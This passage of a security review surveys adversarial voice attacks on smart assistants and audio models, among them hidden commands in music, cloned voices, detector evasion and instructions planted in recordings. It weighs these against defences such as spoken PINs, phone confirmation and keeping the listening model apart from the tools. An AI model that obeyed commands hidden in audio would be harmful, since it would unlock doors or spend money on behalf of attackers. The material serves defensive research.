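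Part of the gap is easy to close, however. Chen and colleagues left perturbations below the masking threshold out of their comparison because earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes them. Ordinary product development may have closed more of the gap. In 2019, Abdullah and colleagues found garbled commands that worked on all 12 systems they tried. Four years later, Wang's team randomised half of the phases in a command, and none of eight commercial systems recognised it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2023 command scored only 0.06 on an intelligibility measure that runs up to about 1. The team may have distorted it too much.

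The premise also matters less than it seems, because an attacker can hide a command in dense music using a perturbation that people hear and ignore. A recogniser that discarded everything inaudible would still receive the command.

### Designing around a check

Adaptive attacks have beaten most of the defences that researchers have tested against them. The attacker doesn't always need access to the detector's internal workings. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes SiFMimicEvader, which trains a copy of a synthetic-speech detector and creates recordings to fool the copy. Those recordings passed well-known detectors, including AASIST, more than 90% of the time.

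The main objection is that a defence can be useful without being unbeatable. Each check adds a condition the attacker's sound must meet. The sound may have to produce the right words, match the owner's voice, still work despite the room's acoustics and go unnoticed, in a single attempt. Evading the attention detector, for instance, lowered AudioHijack's success rate by up to ten percentage points. A manufacturer can also keep the details of a check secret.

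But secrecy offers limited protection when an attacker can buy the same device and test recordings on it. The premise is therefore sound if "can" means that a determined attacker will probably find a way, though it doesn't follow that most attackers will try.

### Variation in rooms, devices and voices

A manufacturer has to set a threshold that works for a hoarse user in a tiled kitchen as well as for a test recording. Calibrating the check for its own microphones removes one source of variation, but the manufacturer can't calibrate it for every room and voice.

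Variation is a problem for attackers too. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) played adversarial examples in a real office. At first none of their attacks produced the exact target phrase, and the one they had optimised for room echoes had the highest word error rate. They then optimised for a narrower range of reverberation times, which probably included the office's own. This raised the success rate to 8.4%, and two of the 50 recordings worked every time.

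The objection is correct, but the problem it raises hurts the defender more than the attacker. An attacker needs only one recording that works in one room and can discard the other 48, but a household will not put up with an assistant that works only in some rooms.

### New attacks and old training data

A detector trained to spot the faults of last year's synthesisers may miss those of this year's, and the error rates in ASVspoof 5 support that. But a detector doesn't have to learn what attacks sound like. It can be trained on genuine speech alone, or it can look for signs of a loudspeaker, which most attacks share.

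Void does the latter. Wang's team found that it detected all the recordings from SpecPatch, an attack newer than Void, but missed 20% of those from SMACK, another newer attack, which changes the rhythm and intonation of ordinary speech until a recogniser mistakes it for similar-sounding words. The premise therefore applies mainly to detectors of synthetic speech and only partly to detectors of playback.

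### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that one command in a million is an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine commands. These figures are assumptions, since nobody knows how common attacks are. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}=\frac{0.000001\times 0.95}{0.000001\times 0.95+0.999999\times 0.01}\approx\frac{1}{10{,}500}$$

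where $p$ is the share of commands that are attacks, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. In a million commands, the detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms and probably one real one.

A household that gives 20 commands a day would get about 73 false alarms a year but, at the assumed rate, would face a real attack only about once every 137 years. Long before then, most people would have turned the check off or learned to dismiss it. The average also hides differences between people, and someone whose voice the detector handles badly could be refused every day.

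The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the alarms to be real. Confirming that rate would take roughly three million genuine commands with no false alarms.

The results improve if the assistant checks only commands that could do real harm. Suppose these make up 1% of all commands and include every attack. One in 10,000 of them is then an attack, and about one alarm in 106 is real. The household gets a false alarm about every 500 days, which is tolerable if it leads only to a request for confirmation. This still assumes that the detector catches 95% of attacks, and that rate is likely to drop once attackers adapt.

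### The 2023 retest of commercial assistants

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the danger is smaller than the attack papers suggest. They examined six kinds of attack: cloned voices, backdoors in speaker verification, fake wake words, garbled speech, adversarial examples, and brief perturbations played over a user's own speech. They played recordings through a loudspeaker to Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Samsung's Bixby and Microsoft's Cortana, and sent audio files to the speech-recognition services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

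For the cloning test, the team copied the voices of ten volunteers with two voice-conversion systems and two commercial cloning services. All the clones passed SpeechBrain, an open speaker-verification system. But none of the clones from the voice-conversion systems or the services' "instant" mode, which needs only a short sample, woke Siri or Bixby. The services' high-quality mode did better, but at least half of its clones still failed, and it needed more than 20 recordings of prescribed text, which would be hard to get from a victim.

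Even so, a clone that fails half the time is a serious threat if the attacker can try several.

In a backdoor attack, someone slips a trigger sound into the recordings a user enrols with, and later plays it to pass the voice check. These attacks failed because the assistants expect a wake phrase, and the trigger isn't one.

A program searched for fake wake words, which are sounds close to the real phrases, such as "hey sirr e". The three best for each device woke the Google Home every time, the Echo and Siri 80 to 100% of the time, and Bixby 70 to 80%. But these sounds are so close to the real phrases that people might recognise them too. Siri responded to a standard male voice in this test, which is puzzling because it had rejected clones of its own users' voices. Its voice check may have been off or looser here.

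The table shows how many out of every ten recordings worked in the speech recognition tests. The cloud services received the recordings as files, while the assistants picked them up through the air.

| Attack | Google, Amazon, Microsoft cloud | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garbled, 2016 method | 9, 9, 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random phases | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
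| Short stretches reversed | 9, 8, 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Speeded up | 5, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reversed and speeded up | 0, 0, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Robust", built for DeepSpeech | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper | 10, 2, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SpecPatch | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMACK | 8, 0, 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only 23 of the 450 over-the-air tests succeeded. SMACK accounted for eight of them, and it can only turn a sentence into another that sounds much like it. Bixby sometimes reversed even that change, as when it corrected "an iPhone is coming" back to "typhoon is coming", presumably because that made more sense. Some of the garbled commands that worked were probably not well hidden. The 2016 method scored 0.57 for intelligibility, which suggests people could make out some of the words.

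FakeBob did no better against the voice checks. Its recordings always fooled the two open systems the team had built them for, but never passed SpeechBrain, Google Assistant, Siri or Bixby.

### Why the attacks failed

Wang and colleagues give several reasons. Most of the recordings targeted a different model and didn't transfer. Commercial voice checks return only yes or no, which gives an attacker little information for improving a recording. The checks on Siri and Bixby also use a fixed phrase, so they may learn the owner's way of saying it as well as the owner's voice.

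Noise was another obstacle. FakeBob's perturbation had to be about as strong as the speech to work over the air, and the assistants tend to ignore noisy wake words. The team confirmed this by playing users' genuine wake phrases with white noise. When the speech was 15 decibels or more above the noise, every device woke. At 5 decibels, Google Assistant woke 70% of the time, Siri 20% and Bixby never.

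Siri and Bixby therefore resist attacks partly because of a trait that also makes them fail to respond to their owners in a noisy room. This supports the premise that robustness involves a trade-off, although here the trade-off affects activation rather than transcription.

Devil's Whisper was the most surprising failure, because its recordings worked so well when submitted directly as audio files. Wang and colleagues tested whether the music was drowning out the command by putting a clearly spoken command into the same music at the same power. The recognisers understood all of these recordings over the air. The team suspects that the devices' preprocessing removes the hidden perturbation before recognition.

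The small samples limit how much one can conclude from each zero. An attack with a 25% success rate would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. But chance is unlikely to explain so many zeros for Siri and Bixby.

### How the defences did in the same study

The retest makes the threat look smaller, but it also weakens the case for signal-level defences. Void's designers had reported an equal error rate of 0.3%. In the retest, Void accepted only 77% of live human speech, so a household that gives 20 commands a day would have four or five refused. It also accepted 26% of simple replays and 18% of cloned voices (the retest paper's text gives 10% for cloned voices). It rejected every recording from FakeBob, SpecPatch and Devil's Whisper.

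WaveGuard's results depended heavily on the attack. For each alteration, the table shows how many out of every ten adversarial recordings it defeated on the model they targeted. The team counted a recording as defeated whenever the model gave a different speaker or transcript for the altered version.

| Attack | Resampling | Quantisation | Mel inversion | Linear predictive coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
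| FakeBob, as files | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| FakeBob, over the air | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| "Robust", built for DeepSpeech | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper | 8 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| SpecPatch | 10 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| SMACK | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Quantisation and linear predictive coding fail against perturbations strong enough to travel through the air. SMACK adds no noise, so the alterations have little to remove. Resampling was among the best here, but in WaveGuard's own tests an attacker who planned for it beat it easily. None of these recordings was designed to get past the filter, so even the high scores are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it. Resampling and mel inversion also noticeably degraded the audio.

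### Why the 2026 attacks did better

Three years later, Xu and colleagues reported that their commands hidden in music worked every time over the air on Gemini, Alexa and Doubao. This does not contradict Wang's test, in which Alexa carried out none of the music-based commands from Devil's Whisper.

The choice of attack probably explains much of the difference. Two older attacks, KENKU and Occam, also did well in the tests by Xu's team, and Wang's team had not retried either of them. So the assistants may not have become weaker since 2023. The new recordings also resemble the spoken command, so they are closer to the clear speech in music that every recogniser understood in Wang's control test.

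FakeBob may have failed for a similar reason. QFA2SR, an attack tuned for transfer, reportedly worked well against commercial voice checks and assistants without querying them. That account comes from a different team, Wang and colleagues, who studied over-the-air detection in 2025. Poor transfer is still common, so these successes seem to depend on careful design.

The targets differed as well. Siri and Bixby resisted attacks best in 2023, and Xu's team attacked neither. Gemini is also a different product from the Google Home that Wang's team tested. A system built on a large language model might be better at guessing a command from poor audio, which would help both the owner and the attacker. No test has isolated this effect.

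Researchers also count success differently. Wang's team counted an over-the-air attack as successful only if the assistant carried out the command. Kingsley (2026) points out in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?* that in the CommanderSong test that produced the 96% success rate, a phone recorded the song and the team then sent the recording to Kaldi. The attack did not have to wake the phone or make it carry out a command.

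The room can also change the result. Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Room for Error*, ran more than eight million simulated attacks meant to spoil transcripts. Accounting for the acoustics raised the word error rates of two open recognisers by up to 94.5% in relative terms. They also object to using a single signal-to-noise ratio to measure both how noticeable the attack is at its source and how strong it is at the victim's microphone. They propose reporting two ratios, because a person beside the loudspeaker and a microphone across the room receive different mixtures of sound.

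Other recent results are weaker evidence about products in people's homes. Sadasivan and colleagues made an open model, Qwen2-Audio, output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X" in every test with audio files. They had full access to the model and acknowledge that the test included no real wake-word detector or payment password. AudioHijack's commercial tests didn't involve phones or speakers either.

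Together, the results suggest that a recording downloaded from an old paper will rarely control a modern assistant, but not that the assistant would resist an attack designed for it.

### Whether physical cues are too costly to fake

A defender could accept that software checks can be beaten and rely on physical ones instead. An attacker who beats a software filter can post the recording online for anyone to use. But an attacker might need special equipment in every victim's home to imitate the sound field of a human head around a ring of microphones. Making a sensor on the owner's glasses vibrate would be harder still, and a burglar would find it easier to break a window.

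This objection is strong for attacks by ultrasound or laser, because the attacker has to control what several microphones receive at once, but it is weaker for cues that a single microphone records. The 2025 survey of threats describes a simple signal-processing attack that fooled both speaker verification and a synthetic-speech detector when researchers played the recordings through a loudspeaker. Researchers had already used modulated replay to show that an attacker can correct for a loudspeaker's frequency response. Nobody seems to have seriously tried to imitate a head's sound field, so we can only guess how difficult it would be.

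Some physical checks need hardware that existing devices lack, and microphone filters can remove the evidence they rely on before it reaches the software. Physical checks also don't help when the audio is an uploaded file.

### The record of real incidents

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a criminal using a hidden voice command against a stranger. The known incidents all involve clear speech, usually from a television.

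The presenter who set off Echo speakers in January 2017 did so by accident. Google's Super Bowl advertisement for Google Home also triggered the devices, apparently by accident, according to *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* (Price, 2017). Price, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, thought Burger King was the first major company to do this deliberately and called its advertisement "malware disguised as TV ads". Google already used the same kind of audio block to protect devices from its own commercials, according to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017).

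A British case shows a signal-level defence failing in ordinary use. A viewer complained that their Echo Dot had placed an order after a man in an Amazon advertisement said "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food". The law firm RPC summarises the complaint in *ASA ruling on Amazon TV ad interacting with AI* (2018). According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Amazon told the UK's Advertising Standards Authority that it marked its advertisements to keep devices from responding. Amazon also confirmed that the viewer's device had ordered cat food that day, so the marking had evidently failed on this device. The harm was limited because Amazon cancels such orders unless the customer confirms them, and the viewer had cancelled this one at once.

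Companies have used inaudible sounds for tracking rather than for giving commands. Kingsley recounts that in March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission's staff warned 12 app developers about code from SilverPush that could use a phone's microphone to pick up inaudible signals from nearby televisions. A year later, researchers found 234 Android apps that listened for such signals, and detected transmitters in four of the 35 shops they visited in two European cities. This shows that near-ultrasound works outside the laboratory, but these apps were written to listen for it. A hidden command has to fool software that wasn't written for that purpose.

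Sugawara's team said they had seen no sign of anyone using laser commands maliciously. Kingsley strongly doubts this but names no case. Loynds (2026), in *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?*, reports that most known attacks on Alexa need physical access or rely on flaws that Amazon has fixed.

The lack of cases is evidence, but not proof, that the threat has been small so far, because a successful attack would leave little trace. The assistant's history would show an ordinary request, and the owner might blame a family member or a misheard word. Criminals also have easier ways to steal money, and until recently an assistant could do little for them. That could change as assistants gain access to email and payments.

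The rarity of attacks, however, is a reason to spend less on signal-level defences, and it also makes the base-rate problem worse. If the true rate is one attack in a hundred million commands, only about one alarm in a million would be real.

### Which premises hold for which attacks

"Decisive" in the table means that the premise alone is enough to defeat a check on the signal.

| Attack | Authority isn't in the sound | Hearing gap is costly to close | Attackers can adapt | Thresholds must be loose | Detectors lag behind |
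| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garbled commands | Not decisive | Weak | Holds | Partly | Holds |
| Commands in music or speech | Not decisive | Partly | Holds | Holds | Partly |
| Ultrasound and laser | Not decisive | Doesn't apply | Little tested | Partly | Weak |
| Replays and clones | Decisive | Doesn't apply | Holds | Holds | Holds for clones |
| Instructions in recordings | Decisive | Partly | Holds | Holds | Little tested |
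| Live speech from a stranger | Decisive | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The case against signal-level defences is weakest for ultrasound and laser attacks. These exploit the microphone rather than a difference between how people and machines hear speech. Honest users do not produce such signals, and a manufacturer can block much of the signal or compare the input from several microphones. Parts of the argument also apply poorly to garbled commands, because newer assistants do not respond to most of them.

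For commands hidden in music, the argument depends mainly on how well the attacker can adapt. A manufacturer that keeps changing its filters might block people who reuse published recordings, but probably not a skilled attacker who has the same device at home.

Replays and clones are much harder to stop, because someone entitled to give the command may also use a loudspeaker or a synthetic voice. When a stranger shouts a command through an open window, the recording is genuine and contains nothing for a detector to find.

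## Checks that do not depend on the signal

An assistant can block an attacker's command by requiring something the attacker lacks, such as a code or the owner's phone. This check works the same way whether the command arrives by laser, in a cloned voice or hidden in a song.

Suppose a family plays a song in the kitchen that contains a hidden command to unlock the front door, and the burglar who made the song is standing outside. The smart speaker transcribes the command perfectly, and no signal-level defence catches it.

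### A spoken PIN

With Alexa, that command alone shouldn't open the door. Voice unlocking is off by default, and the owner has to enable it in the Alexa app, according to Amazon's developer documentation of September 2026. Once it is on, eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20 with Alexa* explains, Alexa asks for a four-digit PIN and unlocks the door only if the PIN is correct.

The song could also guess the PIN. When Schlage's locks gained voice unlocking, three wrong codes disabled it, according to iClarified's *Schlage Smart Locks Gain Amazon Alexa Unlocking* (2018). Three guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeed 3 times in 10,000, so a song that reached a million homes with such locks would open about 300 doors and disable voice unlocking in the rest. The number opened could be higher because people don't choose PINs at random. The sample conversation in Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation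 to Alexa Skills* uses the PIN "one two three four".

A more serious weakness is that the owner has to say the PIN aloud every time, as Consumer Reports noted when the feature appeared. A visitor could overhear it, or malware on a nearby laptop could record it. The burglar's song could then contain the command, a pause and the PIN, much as the recordings in *Alexa versus Alexa* answered Alexa's request for confirmation with a "yes". Schlage recommends changing the PIN regularly. For burglar alarms, owners can set a separate code for Alexa to avoid saying their usual PIN where others can hear it, according to Engadget's *Alexa can control your home security system* (2018). This protects the alarm's keypad, but anyone who overhears the separate code can still use it with Alexa.

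Amazon is stricter about cars. Its *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires developers to protect unlocking with either the carmaker's own PIN or a voice ID combined with the user's Alexa PIN or a one-time password. An attacker who records a one-time password can't use it after the owner has. A carmaker that uses its own PIN should remind owners to reset it every 60 days, and must stop accepting it after three wrong attempts in a row. It may also let owners opt out of the PIN, which removes the protection.

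Purchases have weaker protection. The four-digit code described in Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* is optional. Android Central's *How to prevent kids from making purchases on your Amazon Echo devices* describes a setting that asks for the code only when Alexa doesn't recognise the speaker, so a good enough clone of the owner's voice would bypass it. A child in the house may also learn the code, as Popular Science's *How to keep your kid from ordering four pounds of cookies* points out.

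Amazon's newer shopping assistant can buy a product automatically when its price reaches a target set by the user, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Nobody gives a command at the moment of purchase, so any check has to come when the user sets the target. For messages, calendars and other personal data, Amazon and Google rely mainly on voice matching.

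### Confirmation on a second device

If a voice command to unlock a door sent a request to the owner's phone, a command hidden in a song could not open the door by itself. A burglar would also need the phone, or an owner who accepts requests without reading them.

Infor's *MFA push notifications* describes a working push-notification check for Coleman, a business assistant available through Alexa. The user has one minute to accept a notification on another device. Three failed attempts lock the device out, and each further rejection lengthens the wait, which makes it harder to pester someone into accepting. Alexa's session stays open for only eight seconds, so a user who takes longer to accept has to start again.

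With Infor's notification, the user approves a session rather than a particular action, so a hidden command later in the same session might need no further approval. A notification for the door should therefore specify that someone wants to unlock it.

ServiceNow's voice agents for callers use a six-digit spoken PIN. Its *Soft PIN authentication* rates the PIN as medium assurance and unsuitable as the only check for sensitive operations, and recommends adding a push notification or a code that changes with time. By that standard, a four-digit PIN alone isn't enough to protect a front door.

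### Unlocking the phone first

A phone can require its owner to unlock it before it carries out a risky command. On a locked Android phone, Gemini can control only "non-sensitive" devices such as lights, according to Droid Life's *Now Everyone Can Control Smart Home Devices With Gemini App*. With this restriction, a command hidden in a song might still turn off a lamp but shouldn't open the door.

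This protection ends when the owner unlocks the phone, for example to choose a song. It also depends on the software enforcing the lock properly. Bispham mentions researchers who bypassed the lock screen of a Windows computer by talking to Microsoft's Cortana.

The head of August, a lock maker, told Fortune (2016) that Apple's Siri could unlock its doors but Alexa could not, because Siri was tied to one person and therefore more secure. Yet Bispham recounts a case in which someone could open a house door from outside by shouting a command to Siri, so tying an assistant to one person offers little protection if it accepts commands from others.

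### Limits on what a voice can do

The manufacturer can also prevent voice commands from unlocking doors. SimpliSafe's *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant* explains that either assistant can arm the company's alarm and lock the door, but neither can unlock it. The burglar's song could not then unlock the door, even if it contained the right PIN.

Google says the Gemini phone app can't unlock doors or complete security actions that need a PIN. It sends the user to the Google Home app instead. When Google introduced similar limits, Willison took them as a sign that the company had given at least some thought to prompt injection (*Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, 2024).

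Google's release notes (2026) describe a similar limit on home automations, which can arm a security system but not disarm it. Disarming is riskier because a false command could let in a burglar rather than just cause a nuisance. The limit may be temporary, since the notes describe the missing feature as "no disarm yet".

Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons*, last updated in October 2025, lists unlocking doors and disarming alarms among the functions that developers can offer. Amazon says customers must enable the feature and choose a code before they can disarm an alarm by voice.

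Any such limit also has to cover indirect commands. Schlage says owners can include unlocking in an Alexa routine, a set of actions that run together. If a routine could run without the PIN, a hidden command that triggers it, such as "good evening", might unlock the door.

### Notices and the microphone switch

If the door does unlock, a spoken notice might alert someone in time to lock it again. Kwikset's locks can announce their status through Google Home, according to Google, but the attacker could turn down the volume first, as with a laser attack. The Google Home app can also show the history of a Nest x Yale lock and send notifications about it.

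A notice sent after a purchase can still help. When Alexa+ places an order with another company, that company sends a confirmation email, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. Spoken notices, however, can reveal private information. Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday* advises people who share a home to stop Alexa from reading out the names of products they have ordered.

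A switch that disconnects the microphone would block the song, as well as any ultrasound or laser attack, but it would also block the owner's commands, so it is most useful when everyone is out. Bispham and colleagues pass on advice to unplug the device before leaving home and to keep it away from doors and windows. The family in the example is at home and using the speaker, so the microphone would probably be on.

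Newer assistants may also keep listening for longer. In April 2026 Google began offering a version of Continued Conversation for Gemini on its home speakers and displays. When it is on, the microphone stays active for a few seconds after each answer, so a command hidden in music during that time would need no wake word. Google says the system is now better at telling commands from household chatter, but this may not stop hidden commands, which are designed to be recognised as commands.

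### Whether the request makes sense

The assistant could also consider the circumstances of a request. A request to unlock the door at three in the morning, when nobody has rung the bell and the owner's phone is upstairs, might justify a further check. But a burglar could avoid suspicion by waiting for an evening when the family expects guests.

Bispham proposes putting checks in the dialogue manager, the part of an assistant that chooses a response after the software has transcribed and interpreted a request. The dialogue manager would block suspicious requests and warn the user aloud.

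One proposed defence uses a second recogniser to check whether the sound resembles the words in the transcript. Bispham tested FlexSR, a recogniser based on research into how people recognise words. It accepted none of five garbled commands from the 2016 *Hidden Voice Commands* study, but it also faulted three of the same five commands when a person spoke them clearly.

In another test FlexSR accepted six of 42 nonsense words and rejected seven of 14 real ones. Bispham used a version made to teach pronunciation, so a security version might be less strict. A person spoke the real words and a synthesiser spoke the nonsense, so FlexSR may have been reacting partly to the synthetic voice.

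The other proposal is to translate the request and check whether the assistant still interprets it the same way. Two meanings of an English word often need different words in German. The table shows three sentences that Alexa mistook for other commands, and how many main words each shared with the command it was mistaken for, before and after translation.

| Sentence | Command Alexa took it for | Shared words, English | Shared words, German |
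| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the door, there's a pod in the bay | Open the pod bay doors | 4 | 2 |
| It may force me to be with you | May the Force be with you | 1 | 0 |
| Is low-fat cake a lie? | Is the cake a lie? | 2 | 2 |

The overlap fell in seven of the nine examples Bispham tried. This was only an indirect test, because Bispham counted words without running the translations through a German assistant. The method also wouldn't stop the burglar's song, because the speaker has transcribed "unlock the front door", and translating that into German doesn't change its meaning.

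Bispham suggests recovering from false alarms by asking a question that people can answer easily but bots cannot. Language models have since made this check much weaker against an attacker who can listen and reply. An attacker with only a fixed recording would still struggle with a question they hadn't expected.

### Separating a recording from the user's instructions

If someone in the family uploads the song and asks for its title, the assistant has a clear boundary to enforce between the question, which is an instruction, and the song, which is data.

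One way to enforce the boundary is to train the model to ignore instructions in the recording, which ERASE did successfully for plain speech. Another is to add a warning to the model's prompt, but this did little against AudioHijack. Both methods work only if the model can still distinguish the recording from the user's request while processing them together.

A developer can instead divide the work between a model and a separate program. The model listens to the song and returns an answer, but has no access to locks, email or other tools. The program has the tools, takes instructions only from the user, and displays the model's answer without treating anything in it as a request. Even if the hidden command takes over the model completely, the model can't open the door.

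The attacker could still make the listening model give a false title or a phishing link. Some requests, such as "add the date in this voice message to my calendar", also need information from the recording. If the program accepted only a date from the listening model, the message could not trigger an email, but it could still supply the wrong date. For audio, the case for this design rests more on such reasoning than on experiments.

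The boundary is much harder to enforce when the song plays in the kitchen, because the microphone picks up the song and the owner's voice together. Bispham and colleagues describe a Google Home and an Amazon Echo that kept triggering each other, each processing the other's spoken answer as a command.

One access-control system for Android phones sets separate rules for different audio routes, such as sound that travels from a phone's loudspeaker to its own microphone. Its designers assumed that the phone could reliably identify its owner, which may not be true.

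### The price in convenience and accessibility

Strict limits also block legitimate requests. Nuki, a lock maker, says Google's voice commands for its locks stopped working after the switch to Gemini because of a limitation on actions that need a PIN. Owners could no longer lock or unlock their doors by voice.

In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, Joe reports having used a spoken PIN to open the door while pulling into the driveway, and found unlocking based on the phone's location "very hit or miss" as a replacement. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a discussion on Google's forum, one user went back to the older Google Assistant on a phone and watch to keep the feature. A few complaints don't show how common this is, but users who switch back lose the protection of a safer assistant. Some users also dislike the PIN itself, and one forum thread is titled *How can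 I stop google from asking for a pin*.

These checks can be a much greater burden for disabled people. Someone who can't get out of bed may depend on voice control to let in a carer, and may be unable to pick up a phone to confirm the request. A spoken PIN would still let some people open the door themselves, but not those who have trouble remembering it or whose speech the assistant often misrecognises. Alternatively, the carer could have a code for the lock's keypad and get in without a voice command. The owner of a Nest x Yale lock can manage passcodes and schedule guest access in the Google Home app.
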